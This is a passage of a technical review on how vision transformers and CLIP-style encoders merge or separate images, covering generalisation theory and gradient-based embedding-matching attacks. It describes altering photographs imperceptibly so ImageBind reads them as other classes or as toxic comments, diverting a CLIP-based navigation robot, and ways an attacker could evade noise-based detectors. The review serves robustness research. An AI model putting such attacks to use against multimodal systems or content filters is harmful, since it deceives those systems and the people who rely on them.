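T is often much smaller than K. Kawaguchi and colleagues projected small images from datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, onto three random directions and divided the result into 100 cells (K). Fewer than 30 of these cells (T) contained any of the roughly 60,000 training images. They compared only K with T because η is the same in both bounds, but cells this coarse may make η large.

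Even the logarithm of K is too large for photographs of ordinary size. If the range of each pixel value is split into a dark half and a light half, ln K is about 104,000. For ImageNet's training set, the term is then below 1 only if every image falls into the same cell, which is impossible because the images have 1,000 different labels.

The bound also holds if a fixed function transforms the images first, so one can partition the 1,024-number embeddings instead, provided the encoder was trained on other data. Halving the range of each number still allows at most 188 occupied cells, which is fewer than the number of labels.

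A different weakness comes from η itself, as Than, Phan and Vu (2024) show in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*. When the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, η equals 1 if even one cell contains both a training example that the classifier labels correctly and a possible error. They prove that this happens even to the best possible classifier if the categories overlap, and that no finite partition of the overlapping region avoids it.

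Than and colleagues tested 20 ImageNet models, including four Swin Transformers (a type of ViT), using 10,000 cells centred on randomly chosen images. The improved bound from Kawaguchi and colleagues gave values from 1.34 to 1.53, which are useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Replacing the worst loss difference with the average loss in each cell gave 0.44 to 0.63, while the models' actual error rates were between 0.16 and 0.30. But they estimated those averages from 50,000 validation images, so their tighter bound is largely a measurement of error on new images plus an allowance for chance, and does little to explain why the models generalise.

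### How much data invariance saves

The theory is clearer when the merged images are related by known transformations, such as shifts or rotations. *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) considers inputs made by applying T transformations to a smaller set of base images. If no transformation changes the correct label, an invariant classifier can put all versions of an image into one cell without increasing η.

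The main term of their bound on the gap between training and test error can then be up to √T times smaller. That term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images, so about 1/T as many images can give the same bound. This assumes that the classifier separates the training images by a margin, that its Jacobian's largest singular value never exceeds 1, and that different transformations produce images far enough apart.

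In one example, four shapes can appear at any of 256 positions in a 16 by 16 image, with shifts wrapping around the edges. Invariance to position makes the bound 16 times smaller. Invariance to quarter turns gives no benefit if the only shapes are a circle and a cross, because a quarter turn leaves both unchanged.

Sokolić and colleagues tested the prediction on rotated handwritten digits, using convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. With T = 2, 4 or 8 possible rotations, the ordinary network's generalisation gap was roughly √T times the invariant network's. The ordinary network did worse than predicted with few training images and better with many, which may mean it learned some of the invariance from the data.

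In a second experiment, they penalised differences between the representations of an image and its shifted or mirrored version. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, rose from 76.7% to 79.1% with 5,000 training images and from 93.7% to 94.5% with 50,000.

*Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* (2013) makes a similar argument for linear classifiers. If an object p pixels wide can appear anywhere in a window r times as wide, a classifier working on the whole window needs on the order of r²p² examples. A representation that is invariant to the object's position considerably reduces that number.

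A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the actual error is smaller. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, therefore calculated the exact expected gain in linear regression. They assume normally distributed inputs with d values and a target that is linear and invariant, plus noise with variance σ². For a single output and n > d + 1 training examples, averaging the fitted predictor over all transformations reduces the expected squared error by

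σ² (d − q) / (n − d − 1),

where q is the number of independent linear functions that the transformations leave unchanged.

For a row of 100 pixels and 201 training examples, the ordinary fit has an expected error of σ² beyond the unavoidable noise. If the target is invariant to left-right reversal, q is 50 and averaging removes half of this excess error. If the target is invariant to every cyclic shift, the only linear functions that remain are multiples of the sum of all pixels, so q is 1 and averaging removes 99%. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021) extends the result to kernel methods, which can also fit nonlinear functions.

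These savings require the target to have the same invariance as the model. A trained ViT's equivalence classes don't generally consist of all the shifted or mirrored versions of an image, so none of these formulas gives the ViT's actual saving.

### Why training can merge too much

Jacobsen and colleagues argue that cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, doesn't discourage excessive invariance. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose every training image of a handwritten digit also has one bright pixel whose position reveals the digit. A network that uses only this pixel can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Learning the digit's shape would not lower the loss any further, so the loss doesn't push the network to represent different shapes differently.

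They express this with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let s be the outputs used for classification, r the remaining outputs, and y the label. For a network that preserves all information about the image x,

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; r | s).

Cross-entropy training increases I(y; s). Once s predicts the training labels, r may still contain a second, redundant clue to the label, and the loss does not move that clue into s. If the clue that s relies on is later missing from an image, the classifier fails even though the image still contains enough information to identify the label.

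To test this, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that they could run backwards exactly. It has as many outputs as inputs, and no two images produce the same full output. For ImageNet, only 1,000 of these outputs are class scores. The team combined one image's class scores with another image's remaining outputs and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first.

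The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of the standard network ResNet-18, so the effect wasn't due to unusually poor accuracy. A gradient-based search also found different images with approximately equal scores in ResNet-152, which isn't invertible. Another test used points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. The network classified all the points correctly, yet moving a point from the inner sphere to the outer one could leave the prediction unchanged.

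Jacobsen and colleagues then trained networks on digits with the revealing pixel, as in the example above, and tested them on digits without it. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of the test images. The invertible network misclassified 57.1%. A modified loss, which also discouraged the remaining outputs from revealing the label, reduced this to 34.7%. When background textures revealed the label instead, the modified loss reduced the error rate from 73.7% to 60.0%.

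Both versions of the invertible network had the same architecture, so this comparison is good evidence that the loss contributes to the problem. Changing the loss didn't eliminate the problem, since some errors remained. The experiments concern class scores in older networks, though, not ViT embeddings. The argument could also apply to encoders trained to match images to captions, since their loss doesn't reward encoding details that never help find the right caption, but Jacobsen and colleagues didn't test this.

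### Two separate failures

An encoder can be excessively invariant, over-sensitive, both or neither. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) shows that, locally and for a single output such as the confidence in one class, changes that exploit over-sensitivity run largely along the output's gradient, while those that exploit invariance run at right angles to it. Reducing one failure can worsen the other. In work by Tramèr and colleagues, which the paper cites, training for robustness to small changes made models excessively invariant.

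For a full-rank linear map with as many outputs as inputs, the condition number κ links the two failures. It is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. For an image x and a change Δ, compare the relative change of the output with that of the input:

(‖AΔ‖ / ‖Ax‖) ÷ (‖Δ‖ / ‖x‖).

This ratio reaches its maximum, κ, when x lies in the least sensitive direction and Δ in the most sensitive one. Swapping the two directions gives the minimum, 1/κ. A map that greatly magnifies some relative changes therefore shrinks others by the same factor.

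The map f(a, b) = (10a, b/10) has κ = 100. It sends the image (0, 1) to (0, 0.1), so adding 0.01 to a changes the image by 1% of its length and the output by 100%. It sends the image (1, 0) to (10, 0), so adding 1 to b changes the image by 100% but the output by only 1%. The link between sensitivity in one direction and insensitivity in another applies only to relative changes. A map that multiplies its input by 100 is very sensitive in absolute terms, but its condition number is 1 and it has no insensitive direction.

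The link no longer holds when the map reduces the number of dimensions. For example, the map f(a, b, c) = (a, b) never lengthens a change. Its two nonzero singular values are equal, so a condition number based on them is 1 and doesn't detect that c can change by any amount without affecting the output. Including the zero singular value makes the condition number infinite for every map that reduces dimension, so it can't distinguish a good encoder from a bad one.

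Reducing a ViT's sensitivity in the directions it responds to doesn't shrink its null space, the set of directions it ignores. It also doesn't show whether those ignored directions contain noise or information that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

Nonlinear maps can merge distant inputs even when they preserve all small distances. For example, the map t → (cos t, sin t) wraps a line around a circle without stretching or shrinking it, but sends t and t + 2π to the same point. Local measures, such as the singular values of a ViT's Jacobian, can't detect this kind of collision.

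### Do the classes determine generalisation?

Salman and colleagues argue that understanding how a model generalises and overgeneralises requires knowing which inputs share a representation. Together with the data distribution, these equivalence classes determine the lowest error any head can reach, but not the error of a particular trained head.

In the example of the three animal classes, if class C made up 1% of images instead of 20%, and class A made up 69%, the lowest error the encoder allows would fall from 11% to 3.4%, even though the classes themselves would be the same. With the original shares, a head that labels C "dog" instead of "fox" has an error rate of 15%, which is above the 11% the encoder allows.

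The arrangement of the embeddings matters too. Suppose two kinds of cat have the one-dimensional embeddings 1 and 2, two kinds of dog have 3 and 4, and all four kinds are equally common. A head with a single threshold can separate cats from dogs. If the cats instead have 1 and 3, and the dogs 2 and 4, the equivalence classes are unchanged, but any single threshold misclassifies at least a quarter of the images. A more flexible head could still separate cats from dogs, though it might need more training data.

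An even stronger objection applies to the finite set of 8-bit images. The argument about language models suggests that almost every ViT gives each of these images a different embedding in exact arithmetic. If so, a trained ViT and a random one have the same equivalence classes, with one image in each, so exact classes can't explain why the trained one generalises better. The explanation must then involve which images have nearby embeddings, how those embeddings are arranged, and what the head learns from them.

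Xu and Mannor prove that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it satisfies a weaker form of robustness. This condition compares average losses on whole sets of test and training examples, and doesn't require partitioning the inputs. A model can therefore have excessive invariances and still generalise well on average, if those invariances rarely affect real images.

High average accuracy doesn't protect a model against an attacker, who can choose a rare image. Robustness depends on whether a small change to a real photograph can give it the embedding of something different. The number of equivalence classes and their dimension don't show whether this is possible.

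## Experiments that match one image's embedding to another's

Embedding matching is the most direct way to test whether one image can be changed so that its embedding nearly matches another's. A researcher picks a starting image and a target embedding, then uses gradient descent to adjust the image's pixels until its embedding is close to the target. In 2024, researchers reported that this worked on ViTs for every photograph they tried, usually with changes too small to see.

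### Earlier searches

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wanted to know how much of an image a representation retains. They started from random noise and, apart from some rescaling, minimised

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x),

where Φ(x₀) is the representation of a photograph. The first term pulls the noise towards the photograph's representation. R is a penalty on images that don't look like photographs, such as those with extreme pixel values or abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight.

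Mahendran and Vedaldi tried this on a convolutional network, using 100 photographs. At the last layer, which has 1,000 numbers, the distance between a reconstruction's representation and the original's averaged 8.5% of the typical distance between two photographs' representations. The reconstructions were recognisable but not faithful. A photograph of a flamingo, for instance, produced an image of several flamingos or parts of flamingos at different positions and sizes. Such images are near-collisions with a tolerance of about 8.5%, and Mahendran and Vedaldi call them "practically equivalent" for the network.

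With a penalty 100 times weaker, the error fell to 5.3%, but the images hardly resembled photographs any more. So the penalty largely determined which of the many near-equivalent images the search found.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, replaced the noise with a second photograph. Their search altered this photograph to bring its representation as close as possible to the target's, while changing no pixel value by more than 10 of the 255 brightness levels. In a late layer of the convolutional network CaffeNet, where the representation has 4,096 numbers, the search removed about 88% of the original distance. For 100 random pairs of photographs, CaffeNet gave the altered image the target's label 95 times and never the original label. Five other networks assigned the target's label 97% to 100% of the time.

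Sabour and colleagues also checked whether the altered images had unusual representations. They compared each representation with those of natural images near the target and found that it fitted in about as well as the natural ones did, so the representation alone gave no obvious sign of the alteration.

The matches were specific to one network. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but usually not as the target. The effect didn't require training. In a CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights, the search removed as much of the distance between embeddings as it did in the trained one. The search often failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution images unless the changes became visible.

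Early layers were much harder to match. With the same limit on pixel changes, 66% of the distance remained at the second convolutional layer. Layer size doesn't fully explain this, since a smaller layer just after it was equally hard to match and a larger one further on was easier.

In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) again started from random noise, but their target was a text prompt. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings. They optimised the image to maximise the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and the embeddings of many copies of the image that were randomly shifted, recoloured or made noisy. They also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and enlarged the image in stages from 64 to 224 pixels across.

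Most of their pictures came from a ViT, and many clearly showed what the prompt described, such as a panda working as a mad scientist. They also revealed associations the model had learned. For the prompt "A successful student in university", a second CLIP model classified 98% of the pictures as showing a man.

Even these matches were only approximate. The words closest to the embedding of "A beautiful landscape" were harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains". But the search produced pictures that a safety filter flagged as explicit, and the words closest to such a picture's embedding included several obscene ones.

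### How the search works on a vision transformer

Salman and colleagues, a group at Florida State University, brought embedding matching to ViTs in their study of equivalence structures. For a starting image x₀, a change Δ and a target image x_t, they minimise

L(Δ) = ½‖f(x₀ + Δ) − f(x_t)‖².

The gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels is

Jᵀ(f(x₀ + Δ) − f(x_t)),

where J is the Jacobian at the current image. The difference in brackets has one number for each number in the embedding. Multiplying by Jᵀ turns it into a change for every pixel, with the largest changes where they affect the remaining difference most.

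The loss neither penalises nor limits visible changes. These changes stay small because Jᵀ produces only combinations of the sensitive directions, so no step has a component in the current null space. If f were linear, gradient descent would end at the smallest change that reaches the target.

The earlier map f(a, b, c) = (a + b, 10c) shows this. Take the image (5, 2, 1), with embedding (7, 10), and the target embedding (9, 20). With a step size of 0.01, the first step moves the image to (5.02, 2.02, 2). The third pixel is already correct, because the embedding is very sensitive to it. The first two pixels rise equally, and the gap between their sum and the target of 9 shrinks by only 2% per step, so about 13% of it is left after 100 steps. The search approaches (6, 3, 2), the image with the target embedding that is closest to the start. Other images with that embedding, such as (9, 0, 2),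 are further away.

A step size above 0.02 would make the third pixel overshoot by more with each step. The most sensitive direction therefore limits the step size, and the least sensitive one determines how many steps the search needs.

Salman and colleagues ran most of their searches on the image encoder of ImageBind, a "Huge" ViT with 630 million parameters. Backpropagation gives the product with Jᵀ directly, so the search doesn't have to compute the encoder's full Jacobian J. The search converged in about 25,000 steps with a step size of 0.001, and in about 3,000 with a step size of 0.09.

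They attribute this tolerance for different step sizes to the encoder being approximately linear. But for plain gradient descent on a linear map, a step size 90 times larger should cut the number of steps by a factor of about 90, and here it fell by a factor of about 8. This suggests the linear approximation doesn't hold over the whole search.

### How sensitive the encoder is in different directions

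The group also measured how fast the embedding changes along particular directions, using small steps from a given image. It changed about 100 times as fast along the directions chosen by the search as along random directions, and about 10,000 times as fast as along random directions within the null space. The rate was consistently small across the 10,000 null-space directions tested.

The number of dimensions accounts for part of the first ratio. A random direction in 150,528 dimensions lies mostly in the null space. If the encoder were equally sensitive to all 1,024 directions outside the null space, it would be √(150,528 / 1,024), or about 12, times as sensitive to each of them as to a random direction. The ratio would be roughly 100 if the encoder were equally sensitive to only about 15 directions and insensitive to the rest, which fits the few dominant singular values that the group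 found.

These measurements explain why a search succeeds where random changes do not.

### Two findings from the same altered image

Salman and colleagues report that nearly identical images can have very different embeddings. They altered cat photographs to match the embeddings of images of a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. The results still looked like the original cats, but ImageBind classified them as the targets. They also report that very different images can have nearly the same embedding. They altered photographs of a church, golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and strawberries to match the embedding of a single photograph of a boy holding a tench, a kind of fish. All five then had similar embeddings, and ImageBind gave them the same label.

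As with the earlier cat and racing car, each altered image shows over-sensitivity when compared with its original and excessive invariance when compared with its target. The same search produces both findings, so they aren't independent evidence.

The group also matched the embeddings of random noise images to those of photographs. In another test, they gradually blended a photograph into its altered version, and the embedding moved from the original towards the target at a roughly steady rate.

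The paper also repeats the matching on three smaller CLIP encoders, with embeddings of 512 or 768 numbers, and on five other kinds of transformer. DeiT and Swin learn from labelled images, and Swin restricts attention to local windows. BEiT and ViTMAE learn by predicting hidden parts of an image, while ViTMSN learns to give a partly hidden image a representation like that of the full one. The search worked in the examples shown for all of these models, so the effect doesn't depend on training with captions or on one attention design. But the paper gives no success rates for them.

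### Matching images to text

In ImageBind and CLIP, text and images share one embedding space, so text can also be the target. In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) used the same loss with a text embedding in place of f(x_t). Their targets included 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens, and they reported a 100% success rate at all three lengths.

A match counted as successful if ImageBind assigned the intended comment to the image. This is a weaker condition than near-equality, because the image's embedding only has to fit that comment better than the other candidate comments. The group also plotted the similarities directly, and the altered images were closer to their target comments than different comments were to one another.

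For text targets, the search used a step size of 0.09 and needed about 8,000 steps instead of 3,000. This may be because photographs and sentences occupy different parts of the shared space, so few or no images may have exactly the same embedding as a given sentence. The theory of surjectivity doesn't show whether any image with permitted pixel values has such an embedding.

*Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* (Islam, Salman and colleagues, 2024) showed that images altered to match another image's embedding can divert a robot navigation system that relies on CLIP.

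### The Imagenette study

The most extensive test is in *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (Salman, Shams and colleagues, 2024). It used Imagenette, a set of 13,394 photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, including tench, church, golf ball and parachute. ImageBind classified the photographs zero-shot, meaning without any training on these labels, by choosing the class name whose embedding was closest to each photograph's. It got 83 photographs wrong, an accuracy of 99.38%.

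The group then altered every photograph nine times, once for each of the other classes. For each class, the target was the real photograph whose embedding was closest to the class average. They report that all 120,546 searches succeeded without visible changes to the photographs. ImageBind assigned the altered images to the target classes, so its accuracy fell to zero. The result was the same on three further sets of images, where the task was harder to begin with.

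| Images | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, 10 classes | 99.38% | 0% |
| Imagewang, 20 classes including dog breeds | 75.37% | 0% |
| Selected MS-COCO classes | 62.9% | 0% |
| Selected Open Images classes | 68.88% | 0% |

To measure how much the images had changed, the group compared 1,000 randomly chosen pairs from each of three datasets. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio was between 46 and 49 decibels. A ratio of 47 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.45% of the brightness range, or a little over one level out of 255.

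Salman and colleagues call this a systematic evaluation and contrast it with ordinary zero-shot testing. The 99.38% is an average over real photographs, whereas the 0% is a worst case, measured on images found by searching for ones the model gets wrong. Image classifiers without special protection against such attacks commonly score near zero on them, so the study's main contribution is the scale of its test, which leaves little doubt that ImageBind is vulnerable around almost any photograph of this kind.

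### Why random noise does much less harm

The same study uses a linear approximation to predict what random noise does to the classification. Let d be the difference between the embeddings of two class names. The image gets the first label if its margin m = f(x)·d is positive. If independent noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value, and f is approximately linear, the margin follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation

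σ‖Jᵀd‖.

If m / ‖Jᵀd‖ is 1, the noise flips the label with probability 0.04% when σ is 0.3 and 2.3% when σ is 0.5.

The same ratio gives the length of the smallest change that reaches the boundary between the two labels, which is 1 in this example. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 typically has a length of about 116, because it affects all 150,528 pixel values. The model can therefore label an image correctly under random noise more than 100 times as long as a carefully chosen change that alters the label, so high accuracy on noisy images is no evidence that such changes don't exist.

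The experiment used 100 noisy copies of one photograph from each class. All the copies kept the correct label when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 or less, and errors appeared as the noise increased. However, the paper also shows a noisy tench at 0.3 that ImageBind classified as a church, so the limit may not be exact. The general pattern agrees with what the linear account predicts.

The altered images responded differently to noise. A parachute image whose embedding was matched to a tench's was still classified as a tench with noise of 0.02, so the match isn't an isolated point. With noise of 0.03, most of the noisy copies were classified as a parachute again.

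The linear account can't explain this reversal. In a linear model, random noise is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it, so an image on the tench side of the boundary should cross to the parachute side less than half the time. A majority can cross only if the encoder's curvature makes the noise systematically push the embedding back toward the parachute side. The group notes that the Jacobian's singular values differ between an image and its altered version, but does not identify the mechanism.

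Sabour and colleagues had already tested a linear explanation on convolutional networks. They replaced the network with its linear approximation at the starting image, found the best change to the image for that approximation, and applied it to the real network. At least 80% of the original distance between the embeddings remained, whereas the ordinary search cut it to 50% or less in most layers. A successful search therefore has to keep recalculating the gradient as the image changes.

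### Detecting altered images

The group turned the altered images' sensitivity to noise into a detector. It classifies an image, adds noise, classifies it again, and flags the image if the label changes. On Imagenette, its accuracy depended heavily on the amount of noise:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.03 | 64% |
| 0.04, 0.15 and 0.3 | 100% |
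| 0.7 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 50% |

With too little noise, altered images keep their false labels. With too much, unaltered photographs change label as well.

Islam and colleagues used a variant that measures how far noise moves the embedding instead of whether it changes the label. It reached 96.3% accuracy with a noise level of 0.00001, thousands of times smaller than the levels that worked on Imagenette. The two detectors measure different things on different encoders, so a setting that works for one may not work for the other.

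Both tests used images found by a search that did not account for noise. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for images that keep their false embedding when noise is added. Kazemi and colleagues optimised over noisy copies, although for a different purpose and from a random start. The reported accuracies therefore don't show how well the detectors would work against someone trying to evade them.

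### Do altered images matter for ordinary use?

Salman and colleagues conclude that these models' embeddings have fundamentally limited semantic meaning, and that the models should not be used for critical applications until researchers address the problem. The experiments give good support to one reading of the first claim, that across all possible pixel arrays, similar embeddings don't guarantee that two images show similar things.

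Despite these results, embeddings carry considerable information about what photographs show. ImageBind sorted 13,394 photographs into ten classes with 83 errors, and the pictures that Kazemi and colleagues obtained from CLIP show that its embeddings contain information about objects, scenes and even particular people. The image a search finds depends on the search method as well as the encoder. Kazemi and colleagues' search favoured smooth images that matched under many alterations, and it found pictures resembling the prompt. The Florida State searches started from a photograph and had no such preference, so they found pictures resembling that photograph.

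Mahendran and Vedaldi argued in 2014 that the finely structured noise used to alter images in earlier experiments is very unlikely to occur in natural images. This is the main objection to drawing broad conclusions from altered images. In some of those experiments, imperceptible noise changed a network's predictions. In others, noise gave any two images almost identical descriptions under SIFT, a hand-designed method for representing local image features. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) repeats the argument and suggests that sufficiently regular representations might avoid the problem.

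The noise tests on Imagenette support this objection, because random changes far larger than the optimised ones did not change the labels. Optimised changes matter mainly when someone has a reason to make them and can alter the images a system receives.

Salman and colleagues respond to the apparent conflict with good benchmark results by pointing out that even the largest dataset covers the input space very sparsely. No benchmark can therefore rule out failures elsewhere in the space, but a benchmark can still estimate accuracy on similar photographs. With 13,394 of them, the statistical uncertainty in the 99.38% figure is only about 0.14 percentage points. The disagreement is about which inputs a system has to handle. A program that sorts holiday pictures mostly needs good average accuracy, whereas a content filter also has to withstand people who try to get round it.

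The group also replies that their result doesn't depend on any classifier. An ordinary adversarial attack looks for an image that one particular classifier gets wrong. Embedding matching doesn't use a classifier, so they argue that anything built on the embedding will treat the altered image the same as the target.

This would follow if the embeddings were equal, but they are only close. In a typical search, the cosine similarity reached 0.98, which is a distance of 0.2 for embeddings of length 1. Two perpendicular embeddings are 1.41 apart. Islam and colleagues stopped their searches at thresholds of 0.95 for image targets and 0.75 for text, or distances of about 0.32 and 0.71. At a distance of 0.2, the earlier bound on a head's average error guarantees nothing unless the head's Lipschitz constant is below 5. A more sensitive head could in principle distinguish the altered image from the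 target.

The group also did not test many different heads. In the large tests, the labels came from ImageBind's own comparison with text embeddings. The claim is still plausible for many heads, especially because Sabour and colleagues found that matched representations looked typical of natural images. Training a range of heads on an encoder and giving them the matched images would test it directly.

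The original study also gives few overall figures. It reports success on all the images used and describes some of the examples as strictly random, with no later selection, but it doesn't state the number of searches or the tolerance that counted as a match. The Imagenette study largely fills this gap for ImageBind, but the evidence for the other transformers still consists of examples.

The method was less new than its application to ViTs. Sabour and colleagues had minimised essentially the same distance eight years earlier, with an explicit limit on pixel changes, and tested over 20,000 pairs. The Florida State group's papers don't cite that work. They add evidence from large transformers, targets made of text, and measurements of sensitivity in different directions.

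The older results also cast doubt on the cause Salman and colleagues suggest, which is that transformers don't require inputs to be aligned to have similar embeddings. They also suggest that adding components sensitive to alignment might help. But convolutional networks, networks with random weights and hand-designed SIFT features all show similar effects. A cause specific to transformers can't explain those cases, although it might make the problem worse in ViTs.

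The results are also limited in which models they cover. The searches match a single vector per image, while many vision-language models pass hundreds of patch vectors to a language model. Matching them all at once may require larger changes to the image, and the difficulty of matching early layers in CaffeNet shows that success at one layer doesn't carry over to others. The group left adversarially trained encoders, which learn from deliberately altered images, for future work.

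The newest encoders in these experiments date from 2023. Salman and colleagues restated their conclusion in a February 2025 abstract, but it describes no tests on newer models. Experiments have yet to establish how small a change would make one meaningful photograph match another for the encoders of 2025 and 2026, such as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

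## Experiments that follow paths along which the output does not change

Embedding matching checks only the final image of a search. During the search, the embedding moves from the starting image's to the target's. Other experiments change an input step by step while trying to keep the model's output constant throughout, so they can also show whether two inputs lie in the same connected piece of a class.

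Researchers have mainly used SiMEC, which is designed to keep all of a classifier's outputs constant, and Level Set Traversal, which only prevents the confidence in one class from falling much. Both conditions are weaker than keeping a ViT's whole embedding constant.

### How SiMEC takes a step

Benfenati and Marta (2021), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, introduced SiMEC (Singular Metric Equivalence Class) for small networks whose equivalence classes are curves. Benfenati and colleagues later applied it to transformers. The algorithm repeats four steps:

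1. Compute the pullback metric JᵀJ at the current input.
2. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix. Each eigenvalue is the squared rate at which the output changes along its eigenvector, so the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero span the null space.
3. Choose one of the zero-eigenvalue eigenvectors at random.
4. Move the input along it by a distance of 1/√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue.

At the end, the algorithm moves each point it found to the nearest valid input. A companion algorithm, SiMExp, moves between classes by following eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues in steps of 2/√λ.

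The function f(a, b) = a²/2 + b, whose classes are parabolas, shows where errors arise. At (1, 0) the output is 0.5, the null direction is (1, −1) and the largest eigenvalue is 2. SiMEC therefore takes a step of length 0.71 to (1.5, −0.5), where the output is 0.625. The straight step leaves the curve, as it does with the circles of a² + b². Shorter steps reduce the error, but SiMEC then needs more of them to cover the same distance.

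In this example, every step raises the output, whichever way it follows the parabola, so the errors add up. SiMEC does not correct the output back to its original value. Instead, Benfenati and Marta monitor the path's energy, which is the squared rate of output change summed along the path. They prefer energy to length because computing length requires a square root, and rounding can turn a zero eigenvalue into a small negative number.

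The default step length depends on the network's sensitivity, but the error depends on how sharply the class curves. A step of 1/√λ in the most sensitive direction would change the output by about 1. This is a large change if the outputs are probabilities, because two sets of probabilities are never more than √2 apart. The default step may therefore be too long to follow a curved class closely. Benfenati and colleagues describe the choice of step length as a trade-off between accuracy and the speed of exploration.

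Moving points back to valid inputs adds another error. A step may give a pixel a brightness of 257 when the maximum is 255. Resetting it to 255 moves the image in a direction that generally isn't in the null space, so the output can change. The alternative is to stop at the boundary.

In high dimensions, SiMEC can explore only a tiny part of a class. For a digit classifier whose classes have 774 dimensions, Benfenati and Marta calculate that a full grid would have more than 10^2329 points after ten rounds. SiMEC therefore takes a random walk, generating one point per step. Such a walk rarely visits the same point twice, but it spreads slowly. If all steps had the same length and independent directions, a walk of 1,000 steps would typically end about 32 step lengths from its start.

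### Tests on a digit classifier and on BERT

Benfenati and colleagues trained a small ViT, with four blocks of four attention heads each, to classify handwritten digits. It reached 96.25% accuracy on validation images. In one example, they started from an image of an 8. After 1,000 SiMEC steps the network still classified the result as an 8, and after 1,000 SiMExp steps it classified the result as a 4.

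These walks changed the patch embeddings, not the pixels. To obtain a picture, Benfenati and colleagues limited the vectors to the range found in real data and decoded them with the weights of the patch embedding. Each patch covered 2 by 2 pixels, or four brightness values. If a patch's vector holds more than four numbers, most changes to it don't correspond to any change in the pixels, so the model's output for the decoded picture can differ from its output for the vectors that SiMEC found. Benfenati and colleagues note that steps and decoded pictures don't correspond one to one.

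They therefore fed decoded inputs back into the models. For the ViT they used 14 images of the digit 4. They also tested two versions of BERT, a text transformer, on eight sentences each. One version detected hate speech and the other filled in missing words.

SiMExp generally lowered the probability of the original prediction more than SiMEC did, as intended. In the missing-word task, however, it failed to lower the probability when the predicted word stayed the same. Some of SiMEC's decoded inputs changed the predicted label, so they were outside the original equivalence class. In the hate-speech test, the original label's probability stayed roughly constant even for these inputs. The tests don't separate errors caused by drift from those caused by limiting and decoding the vectors.

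Benfenati and colleagues also used the eigenvalues to rank the words in a sentence by their effect on the output. They tested this on a hate-speech dataset where people had marked the words that justified each label. The average cosine similarity between the method's results and these marks was 0.707, compared with 0.700 for an existing method called Relevancy. The standard deviation across sentences was about 0.3 for both. The team concludes that its method is more effective, but a difference this small is weak evidence.

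### What each step costs

Finding all the eigenvectors of a matrix with n rows takes on the order of n³ operations. On one Nvidia A100, 1,000 SiMEC steps took an average of 339 seconds for the digit ViT and 7,089 seconds (almost two hours) for BERT.

A simpler method that changed digits semi-randomly and checked their labels produced up to 36,000 images in 339 seconds, but most were nearly uniform in colour. On average, only 19 met a minimum level of variation, compared with all 1,000 from SiMEC. This result only partly favours SiMEC, because an image can vary in brightness without looking like a digit.

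A 224 by 224 colour image has 192 times as many pixel values as a 28 by 28 digit, so the same calculation over its pixels would take about 7 million times as many operations. The matrix alone would need 91 gigabytes of memory at 32-bit precision.

In principle, an algorithm could avoid this computation. For an embedding of 1,024 numbers, the null space consists of the directions perpendicular to all 1,024 rows of J. The algorithm could compute those rows by backpropagation, choose a random direction, and subtract the part that lies in their span. That requires solving 1,024 equations instead of finding the eigenvectors of a matrix with 150,528 rows. Very small singular values would still make the result sensitive to rounding.

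### How Level Set Traversal reaches a target

Level Set Traversal needs only one gradient per step. Balasubramanian and colleagues designed it to move from a source image towards a target image from another class, while the classifier stays confident in the source's class. Each step has four parts:

1. Take the difference Δ between the target and the current image.
2. Compute the gradient g of the classifier's loss for the source's label, and remove the part of Δ that is parallel to it. This leaves Δ − (g·Δ / ‖g‖²)g.
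3. Move the image by 1% of what remains.
4. Add a small correction against the gradient, which raises the confidence. It changes each pixel by at most 0.2% of the brightness range.

The walk ends after 400 steps, or earlier if the next step would bring the confidence more than 0.2 below that of the source. The correction always pushes the confidence up instead of returning it to its original value, so the method explores images with high enough confidence and doesn't stay on an exact level set.

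One path started from an image of a goose and moved towards an image of a Scottish terrier. The final image looked like the terrier, but ResNet-50 classified every image along the path as a goose with very high confidence.

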